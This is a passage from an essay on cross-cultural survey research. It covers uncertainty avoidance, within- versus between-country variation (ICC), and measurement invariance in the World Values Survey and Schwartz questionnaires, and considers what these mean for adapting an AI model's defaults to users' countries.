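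Uncertainty avoidance then failed on wider samples. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) used a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, along with existing data, and found that the parts of uncertainty avoidance did not form a single dimension. Approval of restrictive rules was associated with collectivism but not with national anxiety, and the index didn't predict a preference for safe jobs, which is close to what it is supposed to measure. The Hofstede Center, part of a consultancy that works with Hofstede's model, helped to organise the data collection, so the study was unlikely to be biased against it.

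One possible objection was that Hofstede had studied attitudes to work and later researchers had not followed him closely enough. Minkov and Kaasa (2020), in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, therefore analysed answers from more than 50,000 people in 47 countries to questions about work goals and stress. They again found no uncertainty avoidance dimension, and concluded that it was an artefact of the IBM data.

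These results most likely differ because nervousness and attachment to rules go together in Europe but not in the world as a whole. Some evidence also supports the index. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis in which replications of Hofstede's dimensions matched his country differences fairly closely, although the match had weakened over time. Falk and colleagues found that countries high on uncertainty avoidance tend to be less willing to take risks in the Global Preferences Survey, with a rank correlation of −0.38 across 62 countries. This correlation shows that the index isn't pure noise, but it is far too weak for the index to stand in for willingness to take risks. African and South American countries also look more willing to take risks in the survey than on Hofstede's index, while large parts of Europe and Asia look less willing.

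### Security, freedom and danger

In Schwartz's theory, security conflicts with stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement. The European Social Survey measures security through two portraits, one of a person who avoids anything that might endanger their safety and one of a person who wants a strong state to protect them against all threats. A stimulation portrait describes someone who looks for adventures and likes to take risks. In the 2012 figures from GESIS, the two security portraits average 4.77 and 4.82 on a scale where 6 means "very much like me", and this stimulation portrait averages 3.2.

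A country with little taste for adventure may not care much about security either. Germany is below the 29-country average on both security portraits (4.58 and 4.74) and on the risk-taking portrait (2.86). Germans don't simply rate everything lower, because their average across all 21 portraits is almost the same as everyone else's (4.30 against 4.33). GESIS advises against comparing country means on this scale, because people in different countries may use the items differently, so the German figures are only a reason to avoid treating the two values as opposites. Within Germany, the two have a weak negative correlation (−0.19).

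The World Values Survey tells respondents that most people consider both freedom and security important, then asks which they would choose if they had to. In the 2017–2022 wave, most people in most countries chose security, while most Americans chose freedom. The question doesn't specify whether security means safety from crime, war or unemployment, or whose freedom would be lost. Maseland and van Hoorn's objection also applies, because someone living through a crime wave may choose security for temporary reasons. They suggest asking people to choose between whole societies with stated amounts of each good, which would at least give everyone the same starting point.

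The World Risk Poll covers how people see the dangers around them. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, has run it every two years since 2019, and Gallup carries out the interviews. The first edition reached about 150,000 people in 142 countries. Respondents say how worried they are that hazards such as unsafe food, violent crime or severe weather could seriously harm them, and whether they or someone they know has recently suffered such harm. The poll also includes a question about AI. Worry about violent crime is high in much of Latin America, where violent crime is common, so high scores there partly reflect real danger. People can also be well aware of a danger and still be willing to face it.

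### Greece, France and Sweden

The table sets Hofstede's index beside the two GLOBE scores, which come from the project's 2004 volume and run from 1 to 7. On all three, a higher number is supposed to mean more uncertainty avoidance.

| Country | Hofstede's index | GLOBE practices | GLOBE values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 112 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| France | 86 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Sweden | 29 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

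A designer using only Hofstede's index might make a model warn Greeks the most and Swedes the least. Using GLOBE's practices scores, the designer would do the reverse. GLOBE's values scores put Greece first again, but they come from answers about whether society should have clear rules, so a designer who took them as a wish for protection would be misreading them.

All three columns can be right at once. Greek IBM staff scored high on a mixture of stress, respect for company rules and wanting to stay in their jobs, while Greek managers thought their country had too few clear rules and wanted more. A designer could reasonably respond by trying to give Greek users precise, step-by-step help with a tax form. But none of these scores measures willingness to take risks, so they don't justify lecturing Greek users about the dangers of a ski trip, and Sweden's score of 29 doesn't show that Swedes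 like danger.

### What a designer can use

How readily a model warns about a danger should depend mainly on how likely the harm is and whether the user already knows about it. Accident and health statistics are the right source for the likelihood. The World Risk Poll can help assess what people know, because it shows which dangers people worry about little even though many have been harmed by them. Warnings about those dangers are more likely to tell users something new.

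None of the five measures shows when a model should defer to a user's own decision. The Global Preferences Survey comes closest, but it records only what people choose for themselves. The woman who would take €120 over the draw hasn't said that anyone should stop her or her neighbour from gambling. The European Social Survey includes a more relevant item. Its portrait of someone who wants to make their own decisions averages 4.83, about the same as the two security portraits. Europeans can evidently want both to be safe and to decide for themselves, so a high security score is a poor reason to overrule them. If a healthy adult has heard the dangers of a solo winter hike and still wants help with the route, the survey evidence gives a model no reason to refuse.

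A model's refusal is easier to defend when the risk falls on other people, as when someone wants to fly a drone over a crowded beach. The closest survey items are the question about freedom and security and the portrait about a strong state, since both concern limits that protect people. But the portrait is explicitly about government, and many respondents probably have government in mind when they choose security over freedom. A voter who accepts limits from a government she can vote out and take to court may not accept them from a software company.

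Uncertainty avoidance should matter most for how a model presents uncertain answers. Some users may want one clear recommendation, and others the full range of possibilities with rough odds. The available indices contradict each other, so a developer would learn more by showing users in each country both versions of the same medical answer and asking which one helped them decide.

A user's willingness to take risks is relevant to a question about investing, and the Global Preferences Survey measures it better than the other sources do. If a model knows only the user's country, it could start by assuming that country's average. But around nine-tenths of the variation is between people in the same country, so the model would do better to ask how much the user can afford to lose and how they would feel about losing it.

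## Separating disagreement between countries from disagreement within them

Willingness to take risks varies mostly within countries, and anyone who plans to set a separate alignment target for each country needs to know whether views on obedience, divorce and religion do too. Separate targets for Indonesia and Sweden will suit most people in each country if Indonesians mostly agree with one another and disagree with Swedes, but will achieve little if both populations are split in much the same way.

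### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups, here countries:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the country means around the overall mean, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of individuals' answers around their own country's mean. If, on a ten-point scale, country means have a standard deviation of 1 point and answers within each country have a standard deviation of 3 points, the ICC is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

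The ICC can be low even when people disagree strongly. If half the people in every country say yes to a question and half say no, the ICC is zero, even though people disagree as much as a yes-or-no question allows. A developer could reasonably use one default answer worldwide if nearly everyone agrees, but not if every country is evenly split.

Two countries can also differ greatly in their answers and still take the same side. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared 60 countries in the World Values Survey. On trust in science, the answers of Indians and Libyans overlapped by only 42%, the lowest figure for any pair. Yet most people in both countries trust science, with a median score of 6.33 out of 10 in India and 9.67 in Libya. The average was above the midpoint in all 60 countries.

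### Which topics divide countries most

The broadest set of ICCs comes from Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*. They calculated the ICC for 243 variables from the seventh wave of the WVS, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They then averaged the ICCs by topic, once using the survey's own headings and once using seven topics to which 20 English-speaking graduates had assigned the questions.

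Differences between countries accounted for 31% of the variation in attitudes to sexuality, the highest share of any topic, and 26% for religion. The share was 17% for both migration and corruption, and 9% for science and technology. Under the survey's own headings, qualities in children and membership of organisations also averaged less than 10%. The importance of family hardly varied by country. No variable exceeded 50%, so even the most divisive questions showed more variation within countries than between them.

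Some researchers object that countries are arbitrary units, since borders cut through regions and group very different places together. Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with 7 cultural zones, 791 regions, and 3,524 towns and villages. The same topics scored high and low each time, with correlations above 0.92.

Changing the set of countries mattered more. Adding the European Values Study brought the total to 88 countries but cut the variables to 139, and the new ICCs correlated with the old ones at only 0.60. A question's ICC depends on which countries are included, because adding many European countries changes both the spread of the country means and the mix of people within countries. A company whose users are mostly in Europe, or mostly in the Gulf, should therefore calculate ICCs for the countries it serves.

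Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, found that countries differed most in religiosity, family roles and ethnocentrism, rather than in the basic values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Most of their respondents were students, who may differ less between countries than the general public does, but religion also stands out in the WVS results, which come from national samples.

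### Shared values and shared institutions

Fischer and Schwartz had already reached a similar conclusion about basic values. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values. Besides the WVS, they used Schwartz's own value survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the portrait questionnaire, with 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries. The three surveys measure values differently, so a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain all three results.

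One objection is that people may judge themselves against those around them. A Japanese respondent who is less conformist than her neighbours may rate conformity as unimportant to her, even if she would seem very conformist in Denmark. If everyone did this, the measured differences between countries would shrink. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for differences in how people use rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations.

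Schwartz later argued that culture is a system of norms behind a society's institutions, such as its schools, courts and workplaces. On this view, culture puts pressure on people whether or not they accept it, and it need not consist of values they share. A low ICC for personal values is then compatible with a strong national culture.

The distinction matters for advice. A woman who wants to leave her husband may have no objection to divorce but still need to know how her family, employer and local court are likely to treat her. Knowing her country helps a lot with that question, but much less with working out what she wants. In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that comparing societies and comparing individuals' minds are different tasks, and that researchers have held back progress by confusing them.

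### Picking two people at random

To see what an ICC means for individuals, imagine two countries whose answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. One country's mean is one between-country standard deviation above the overall mean and the other's is one below, so the gap between them is $2\sigma_b$. Dividing by the spread within each country gives

$$d = \frac{2\sigma_b}{\sigma_w} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\text{ICC}}{1-\text{ICC}}}$$

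With an ICC of 0.10, $d$ is 0.67. The two distributions overlap by $2\Phi(-d/2)$, or 74%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random person from the higher country has a $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, or 68%, chance of scoring above a random person from the lower one, compared with 50% if the countries were identical.

The table applies the same formulas to the topic averages from Palikot and colleagues. The last column, $1-\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$, is the fraction by which the typical error in guessing one person's answer falls when we guess their country's mean instead of the overall mean.

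| Topic | ICC | Overlap | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher | Fall in guessing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 75% | 67% | 5% |
| Economy | 13% | 70% | 71% | 7% |
| Migration | 17% | 65% | 74% | 9% |
| Corruption | 17% | 65% | 74% | 9% |
| Religion | 26% | 55% | 80% | 14% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 50% | 83% | 17% |

Even for sexuality, guessing a user's view from their country alone is only 17% more accurate than guessing with no information about them. But the gap between the two countries is still large. If one person is picked at random from each, the person from the more permissive country will be the more permissive of the two about five times out of six.

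Real answers often bunch at one end of the scale, so these figures are approximate. Two real countries picked at random would on average be only about 1.1 between-country standard deviations apart, so the imaginary pair is further apart than most real pairs, though some real pairs are much further apart than that. Hanel and colleagues found that on sexual and other personal morality, such as abortion and homosexuality, the overlap between Pakistan and the most permissive countries, the Netherlands and Sweden, was as low as 6%. A single default for Pakistan and either of those countries would be badly wrong for most people in at least one of the two.

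### Obedience can diverge and still divide each country

Qualities in children can have low ICCs even though obedience is one of the values on which countries have diverged most, because Jackson and Medvedev measured the spread of the country means without comparing it with the spread of individuals. The standard deviation of the country means rose by 42%, so their variance roughly doubled. If countries had accounted for 5% of all variation at the start and disagreement within countries had stayed the same, countries would now account for just under 10%.

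For example, Australia and Pakistan differ by 31 points in their latest surveys (18% against 49%), but with equal numbers of people from each country, that gap accounts for only 11% of the variation in their answers. The 7-point gap in their first surveys accounted for about 0.5%. By this measure, the difference between the countries has grown about twentyfold, but it is still much smaller than the disagreement within them.

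Based on the latest figures, two Pakistanis picked at random would give the same answer 50% of the time, a Pakistani and an Australian 51%, and two Australians 70%. Pakistanis are so evenly split that they agree with each other no more often than they agree with foreigners. A target for Pakistan that put obedience first would therefore reflect a priority that half the country's respondents left off their list. Most Australians left it off too, so a target without it would fit them.

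Nationality probably accounts for more of the variation in answers about obedience than the average for all the child qualities suggests. Across the twelve countries compared earlier, from Japan to Nigeria, it accounts for a little over a fifth. The figure for all countries is likely to be lower, because those twelve include many near the extremes. But the result fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that conformity was the one kind of value that people within a culture seemed to share. A designer should check the ICC of each question before using it, because a topic with a low average can include a question with a high ICC.

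### Why a classifier can still tell countries apart

Agarwal and colleagues seem to have found much stronger national differences. They took 100 survey respondents from each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and trained a simple statistical classifier to predict a person's country from all of their answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The classifier could do this because it combined many answers, each of which gives a little information about a person's country. In the example with an ICC of 0.10, a single answer is enough to pick the right one of two countries 63% of the time. If further questions separate the countries equally well and their answers are uncorrelated within each country, the gap between the countries, relative to the spread within them, grows with the square root of the number of questions. Ten questions would then give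 85% accuracy and twenty would give 93%. In practice, accuracy rises more slowly because answers are correlated within countries. For example, someone who accepts abortion is more likely to accept divorce, so the second answer adds less information.

In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) tested small and large sets of questions. With ten questions on basic values, their models distinguished Americans from Japanese 73% of the time, Americans from Chinese 75% and Japanese from Chinese 82%. With up to 189 questions, they distinguished Americans from people in each of 59 other countries with an average accuracy of 95.5%. The two analyses processed the answers differently, so the number of questions may not explain the whole improvement.

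Many of the questions that best distinguished countries were not about values. Whether someone had signed a petition was the most important question in about half of the comparisons involving the United States. In about 70% of those involving China, the most important question was about belief in God, the importance of religion or attendance at services. A classifier can also pick up differences in translation or in how people use rating scales, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the countries hold distinct values.

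A developer usually faces the opposite problem from the classifier. The classifier predicts a person's country from their answers, while a chatbot may know the country and have to guess what the person thinks about one subject. Even if dozens of answers can identify someone as Brazilian with near certainty, their nationality is a poor guide to their view on private ownership of business.

### Averaging makes countries look more uniform

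In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the country as the right unit for studying culture. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and subcultures in orbit around a centre. When they averaged individuals' answers within towns and regions, differences between countries accounted for most of the remaining variation. They call this the "miracle of aggregation", because averaging removes random noise and leaves each nation's central tendency.

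When researchers average answers within towns, countries account for a larger share of the variance, partly for arithmetic reasons. Suppose that share (the ICC) is 10% for individual answers, and researchers average the answers in groups of 25 people, about the number per town or village in Palikot and colleagues' data. If the towns in a country differ only by chance, the variance within countries falls from 0.90 to 0.036, while the variance between them stays at 0.10. The country's share rises from 10% to 74%, although the individual answers are the same.

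Averaging a country's survey responses removes noise, such as misheard questions and careless answers, which makes the result more accurate. But it also removes genuine disagreement between people in the same country, and it can't separate the two. Losing both may not matter much in a study of why national laws differ, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so its developer needs to know about the disagreement.

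Akaliyski and colleagues also found that ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups added very little explanatory power once they had taken country into account, a finding that averaging doesn't undermine. So although country is a weak guide to individuals, that doesn't mean another category would do better.

### Country, age, education or religion

Hanel and colleagues measured how much the answers of different groups overlap on 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust. Two countries overlapped by 84% on average, two religious denominations by about 90%, two income, education or age groups by 96%, and men and women by 97%. If a developer can use only one of these facts about a user, country is usually the most informative.

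Age matters more on some subjects. People born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990 overlapped by only 65% on how much they valued adventure and excitement, while the average pair of countries overlapped by at least 71% on every measure. This compares the two most distant age groups with an average pair of countries, so it doesn't show that age is the better guide for everyone. But a travel assistant has more reason to ask about comfort when told that a user is 80 than when told only that the user is German.

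Education looks important for views on sexual morality, where the least and most educated people overlapped by 74%. But some of that gap probably reflects differences between countries, because Hanel and colleagues pooled people from all 60 countries, and people with no schooling are concentrated in the poorer ones. A developer who wanted to take education into account would first need to check that it still made a difference within each country.

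The figures for religion need similar care because a category such as "Muslim" or "Roman Catholic" covers people in many countries with different levels of observance. This may be why denominations overlap so much. A user who asks how to plan a wedding that follows Catholic teaching has given much more specific information than a survey category does. Religion is then a better basis for the answer than country, because the user has chosen it as the standard.

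Country is the sensible unit when a request is about a national institution or how other people are likely to react. It is also a reasonable starting point on sex and religion when there is no other information about the user, as long as anything the user reveals takes priority. On science and most economic questions, a separate target for each country would add little accuracy and risk stereotyping people.

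Developers who want to offer a few versions of a model might do better to group people directly by their values. *Endogenous Partitions*, a study of social divisions, measures how much antagonism over values remains after researchers divide a society into groups. It reports that dividing people by gender reduces this antagonism by an average of 1.29%, and dividing them into two education groups reduces it by 2.96%. Groups based on the values themselves reduce it more, and in most countries two or three groups provide most of the benefit. A developer could describe two or three such outlooks on raising children and let each parent choose one, without asking where the parent comes from.

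## Testing whether answers mean the same thing across countries

Every comparison between countries so far has assumed that an answer means the same thing wherever someone gives it. The 31-point gap between Pakistan and Australia on obedience shows a difference in values only if people in both countries understood the question and chose their answers in the same way. Sokolov treats an answer as the sum of the person's real preference, an error particular to that person, and an error shared by everyone interviewed in the country. Averaging a country's answers removes most of the personal error but none of the shared error, however many people researchers interview.

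### How a whole country's answers can shift

Translation is the easiest source of shared error to document. According to Good Authority, the 2001 Vietnamese version of the WVS translated "Having the army rule" as a phrase meaning "The role of the military". Vietnamese respondents who answered "very good" may have been praising the army without wanting it to govern.

*"Church attendance" question in WVS-5* (Rudnev, 2016) compares how nine questionnaires from Islamic societies translated a question about prayer. Only the Moroccan and Malaysian translations were clearly about praying. The other seven were about going to the mosque or were ambiguous, so a woman who prays daily at home could look devout in one country's data and lax in another's. Countries can also copy each other's mistakes, as in a case from the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys where one country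 translated "wealthy" as "healthy" and others reused the translation.

People also use rating scales differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, and some prefer the ends of a scale while others stay near the middle. In 1995 the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in North America, and that students in the United States chose the extremes most often.

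Sokolov gives a hypothetical example of how much differences in response style could distort comparisons between countries. In it, nearly everyone in two countries approves of something equally and rates it on a four-point scale. If people in one country favour the extremes, their average will be close to 4, and if people in the other avoid them, theirs will be close to 3. That gap is about a third of the distance from 1 to 4, even though the two countries agree. The example is a worst case, and Sokolov notes that differences in response style between countries are often small. Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that response habits did not alter their comparisons of averages.

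A third problem is that people judge themselves against the people around them. Fischer and Schwartz ruled this out as an explanation for their own results, but the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues found evidence of it in 2002. They reported that experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic than North Americans, but ordinary questionnaires did not show this difference. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group that respondents compared themselves with.

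Finally, people may be afraid to answer honestly. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg measured this in China in a 2019 study. They gave one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a statement supporting the regime. Respondents reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one person thought of the regime. The difference between the two groups' averages estimated support for the regime. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when the researchers asked directly.

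Missing answers are hard to interpret. Kostenko and Strebkova (2019), who compared the WVS with another survey of Arab countries, report that 55% of respondents in Morocco gave no answer to questions about democracy. Respondents may have been afraid to answer or unfamiliar with the wording, or interviewers may have hurried past the questions.

### The model behind the test

Researchers can't check every translation and every respondent's state of mind, so they look for signs of shared error in the answers themselves. To do this, they need several items that reflect the same latent variable, something they can't observe directly, such as respect for authority. With a single item, they can only assume that it works the same way in every country.

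The standard model treats an answer as an intercept, plus a loading times the latent value, plus error:

$$y_{ijg} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Here $y_{ijg}$ is the answer of person $i$ in country $g$ to item $j$, and $\eta_{ig}$ is that person's position on the latent variable. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the expected answer rises when the latent value rises by one unit. The intercept $\nu_{jg}$ is the expected answer of someone whose latent value is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ is the remainder.

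Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in two countries but an intercept of 2.0 in the first and 2.6 in the second, perhaps because the second translation is easier to agree with. For people with a latent value of 1, the expected answer is 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 in the first country and 3.4 in the second. This gap of 0.6 is the same at every latent value, so the countries' averages will differ by 0.6 even if their people hold identical values. The same bias can hide a real difference. If people in the first country have latent values 0.75 higher, their answers rise by 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the two averages come out equal.

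Unequal loadings are harder to correct for than unequal intercepts, because the size of the error depends on the person's latent value. If two countries both have an intercept of 2.0 but have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, the expected answers of people with a latent value of 1 differ by 0.4 between the countries. For people with a latent value of 3, they differ by 1.2.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

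In multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fit this model to all the countries at once and add restrictions in three steps.

| Level | What must be equal across countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern: the same items load on the same latent variable | Nothing numerical yet, but the countries appear to share the concept |
| Metric | The pattern and the loadings | How the latent variable relates to other things, such as age or voting |
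| Scalar | The pattern, the loadings and the intercepts | Country means |

At the configural step, each country keeps its own loadings and intercepts. The researcher checks that the model fits and that every loading has the expected sign and is large enough to matter, with 0.3 as a lenient minimum. The metric step makes the loadings equal across countries, and the scalar step also makes the intercepts equal. Each restriction tends to worsen the fit, so the researcher has to decide how large a decline to accept.

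With tens of thousands of respondents, an ordinary significance test detects differences too small to matter, so most researchers instead look at two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) is close to 1 when a model fits well, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is close to 0. Under the most popular rule, which the methodologist Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007, a step fails if the CFI changes by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA by more than 0.015. Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, points out that Chen's simulations had only two groups. For surveys with more than ten countries, other methodologists have suggested relaxing the limits at the metric step to 0.02 for the CFI and 0.03 for the RMSEA.

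Failing the test is evidence of a problem, but passing it doesn't rule out bias that affects every item equally. Suppose three items each have a loading of 0.8. If one country's average is 0.6 too high on a single item, that item stands out and the scalar step will tend to fail. But if a habit of agreeing raises all three averages by 0.6, the result looks exactly like a population whose latent values are 0.75 higher, and the scale passes. Questionnaire designers can reduce this risk by wording some items in the opposite direction, so that a habit of agreeing raises some scores and lowers others.

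Researchers rarely test their scales for measurement invariance. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023), in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, examined 929 comparisons in 96 psychology articles and found that the original researchers had tested only 4% of them. They then ran 174 tests themselves, of which only 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. The comparisons included experimental groups and repeated measurements, so failure is common even when no translation is involved.

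### Methods that tolerate small differences

Loadings and intercepts are unlikely to be exactly equal across sixty countries. Two newer methods allow them to differ slightly, on the assumption that small differences will not distort the country means much.

Approximate Bayesian invariance starts from an assumption about how far each country's loadings and intercepts are likely to be from the average across countries, which the researcher expresses as a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, 95% of countries should be within about 0.2 of the average, and with a variance of 0.05, within about 0.44. In the example above, the intercepts of 2.0 and 2.6 are each 0.3 from their average, which would be surprising with a variance of 0.01 but not with 0.05.

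The researcher then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data. The main measure is the posterior predictive p-value, which is around 0.5 for an excellent fit. Values below 0.05 usually count as a failure.

Early simulations suggested that a variance of 0.05 was safe, but Sokolov cites later ones in which accurately recovering the ranking of countries required a variance between 0.005 and 0.01. A scale that passed at 0.05 may therefore be less comparable across countries than the published result implied.

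In the alignment method, the researcher first fits the configural model, with every country's latent mean set to 0 and its latent variance to 1. A program then searches for the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries without changing the fit. If a country is high on only one of many items, the program will usually attribute this to that item's intercept, with little effect on the country's latent mean.

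The program also reports which loadings and intercepts still differ. Methodologists have proposed limits of 20%, 25% or 29% on the share that differ. When the share is higher, researchers can run simulations to check whether the method still recovers the means. Alignment suits data in which most items behave alike and a few differ greatly. The Bayesian method suits data with many small differences that cancel out, but it can give biased means when a few countries are very different from the rest.

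### How the WVS indices did

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested both axes of the cultural map and found little evidence that either exists as a consistent orientation in people's answers. Welzel's newer pair, secular and emancipative values, did somewhat better but did not seem very comparable outside a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. This is a problem for measuring a language model's distance from, say, Nigeria on the map, because a country's position may partly reflect how its people answer questions rather than what they value.

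Their test of emancipative values was narrow, though. It covered eleven of the index's twelve items and four of Welzel's ten cultural zones. Sokolov (2015) notes in *Index of Emancipative Values* that a single country represented each of three zones: Spain, Germany and Nigeria.

Sokolov's 2018 study used all twelve items and all ten zones, with data from the sixth wave (2010–2014). The Emancipative Values Index (EVI) failed at the configural step. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was too small, not significant or negative. The model ran only after Sokolov dropped the item on men's right to scarce jobs in three zones and the item on free speech in five.

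The items on independence, imagination and obedience in children were among those that failed. The table compares their standardised loadings in six of the zones with those of the three items on sexual and reproductive choice, using figures from Sokolov's supplementary material. The square of a loading is roughly the share of variation in the answers that the latent variable explains.

| Zone | Independence | Imagination | Not obedience | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce |
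|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic East (Middle East and North Africa) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Indic East (South and South-East Asia) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Sinic East (China and its neighbours) | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reformed West (Protestant Europe) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Returned West (formerly communist Central Europe and the Baltics) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
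| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

In the Islamic East, the "autonomy" variable accounts for 84% of the variation in whether people leave obedience off their list and only 7% of the variation in whether they choose independence. In the Returned West, it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in obedience and 62% in independence. An autonomy score therefore largely reflects rejection of obedience in the Islamic East but has almost nothing to do with it in the Returned West.

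This undermines the earlier comparison in which China had a higher autonomy score than the United Kingdom or the United States, because that score relied heavily on independence. In the Sinic East, independence has a loading of only 0.11, so choosing it is a very weak guide to whether a person also values imagination or rejects obedience. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of a child who can look after itself, which is compatible with strict parenting. The loadings can't confirm that explanation, but they are a good reason not to read the Chinese score as a wish for more personal freedom.

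The child-quality items are hard to factor-analyze because respondents can choose no more than five qualities, which makes their answers depend on one another. Sokolov accepts that this may explain some of the low loadings, but argues that the index fails because the loadings vary between zones, which the five-choice limit doesn't explain. The gender-equality items, which use ordinary agree-or-disagree scales, also failed.

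The loadings are also unstable over time. The loading for obedience in the Returned West, 0.08 in this wave, was 0.56 one wave earlier and 0.72 in the third wave. Different countries took part each time, so the 0.08 is probably not a lasting feature of the region. This instability means that a researcher can't work out a correction from one wave and apply it to the next.

Sokolov concludes that researchers should not use the full index to compare countries. Welzel disagrees, most recently in Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*. The test was about combining items into a score, and it did not show that the separate percentages for obedience are wrong. Researchers cannot run this kind of test on a single item, so the gap between Pakistan and Australia remains untested. The best available check is to read the two translations and ask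 respondents what they understood the word to mean.

### The items that passed

The items on homosexuality, abortion and divorce did best, with high loadings in all ten zones, but they still clearly failed the exact test. The CFI fell from 1.000 at the configural step to 0.911 at the metric step and 0.557 at the scalar step, when the usual rule allows a change of 0.01. The RMSEA rose from 0 to 0.126 and then 0.199. A model with one latent variable and three items always fits perfectly before a researcher adds restrictions, so the perfect fit at the configural step isn't evidence of anything.

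The items passed the approximate Bayesian test across the ten zones with a variance of 0.01 when Sokolov used divorce as the reference item, which researchers need to fix the scale of the latent variable. They failed at that variance when he used homosexuality instead. With a variance of 0.05, they passed whichever item he used.

Sokolov's article reports that approximate invariance also holds across all WVS countries, but the results in its supplementary material vary by wave. With a variance of 0.05, the first, second, third and fifth waves passed, the fourth failed and the sixth was borderline. The fourth passed once Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the sixth improved considerably without Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine.

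All of these are Muslim-majority societies, and in most of them views on homosexuality were less closely tied to views on abortion and divorce than elsewhere. Sokolov's explanation is that Islamic law treats homosexual activity as a crime but allows abortion and divorce under some circumstances, so people judge them separately. If so, the mismatch reflects a real difference in values more than a fault in the survey. Pakistan fits this explanation less well, because its loading for homosexuality was close to zero in the fourth wave but above average in the sixth. Loadings are hard to estimate when nearly everyone in a country answers "never justifiable", because the answers vary so little.

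A designer who needs country means on sexual and reproductive choice can probably use plain averages for a rough ranking. In most waves, these averages correlated at more than 0.9 with the means that Sokolov adjusted for measurement error, although the correlation fell to 0.82 in the fourth wave. Countries also differ most on this subject, and a small bias is less likely to reverse a large gap. Small gaps and positions in the middle of the ranking are much less reliable.

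In the 2021 study, Sokolov tested two short scales about democracy across 60 countries, with mixed results. The first measures whether respondents consider free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women essential to democracy. It did not do well enough on the standard test to allow accurate comparisons between countries, and the Bayesian method didn't help, but alignment produced reasonably precise country means. The second scale failed even configural invariance. It measures whether respondents consider it essential to democracy that religious authorities interpret the laws, that the army takes over from an incompetent government, and that people obey their rulers.

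Indonesians and Japanese differed so sharply on the last of those items that response habits alone are unlikely to explain the gap. But "obeying rulers" could mean submitting to a strongman in one country and following the law in another. Sokolov similarly argues that no democracy could survive if its citizens stopped obeying their government's decrees. A designer shouldn't take the Indonesian figure as evidence that Indonesians want a more authoritarian chatbot.

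### Schwartz's questionnaires

Schwartz's values have a better record, mostly in Europe. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz published a test of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey, using data from 20 countries. They could not separate all ten values, so they merged some to leave seven. The loadings were then similar enough for metric invariance, but the intercepts were not similar enough for scalar invariance. Researchers could therefore compare how strongly conformity goes with, for example, opposition to immigration in Poland and Portugal, but not whether Poles are more conformist than the Portuguese. This is consistent with GESIS's advice against comparing country means on this scale.

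Translation probably accounts for part of the problem, because countries that share a language tend to give more comparable answers to these portraits. There are also only 21 portraits for ten values, so most values have just two, and if one is understood differently across countries, only one is left to compare.

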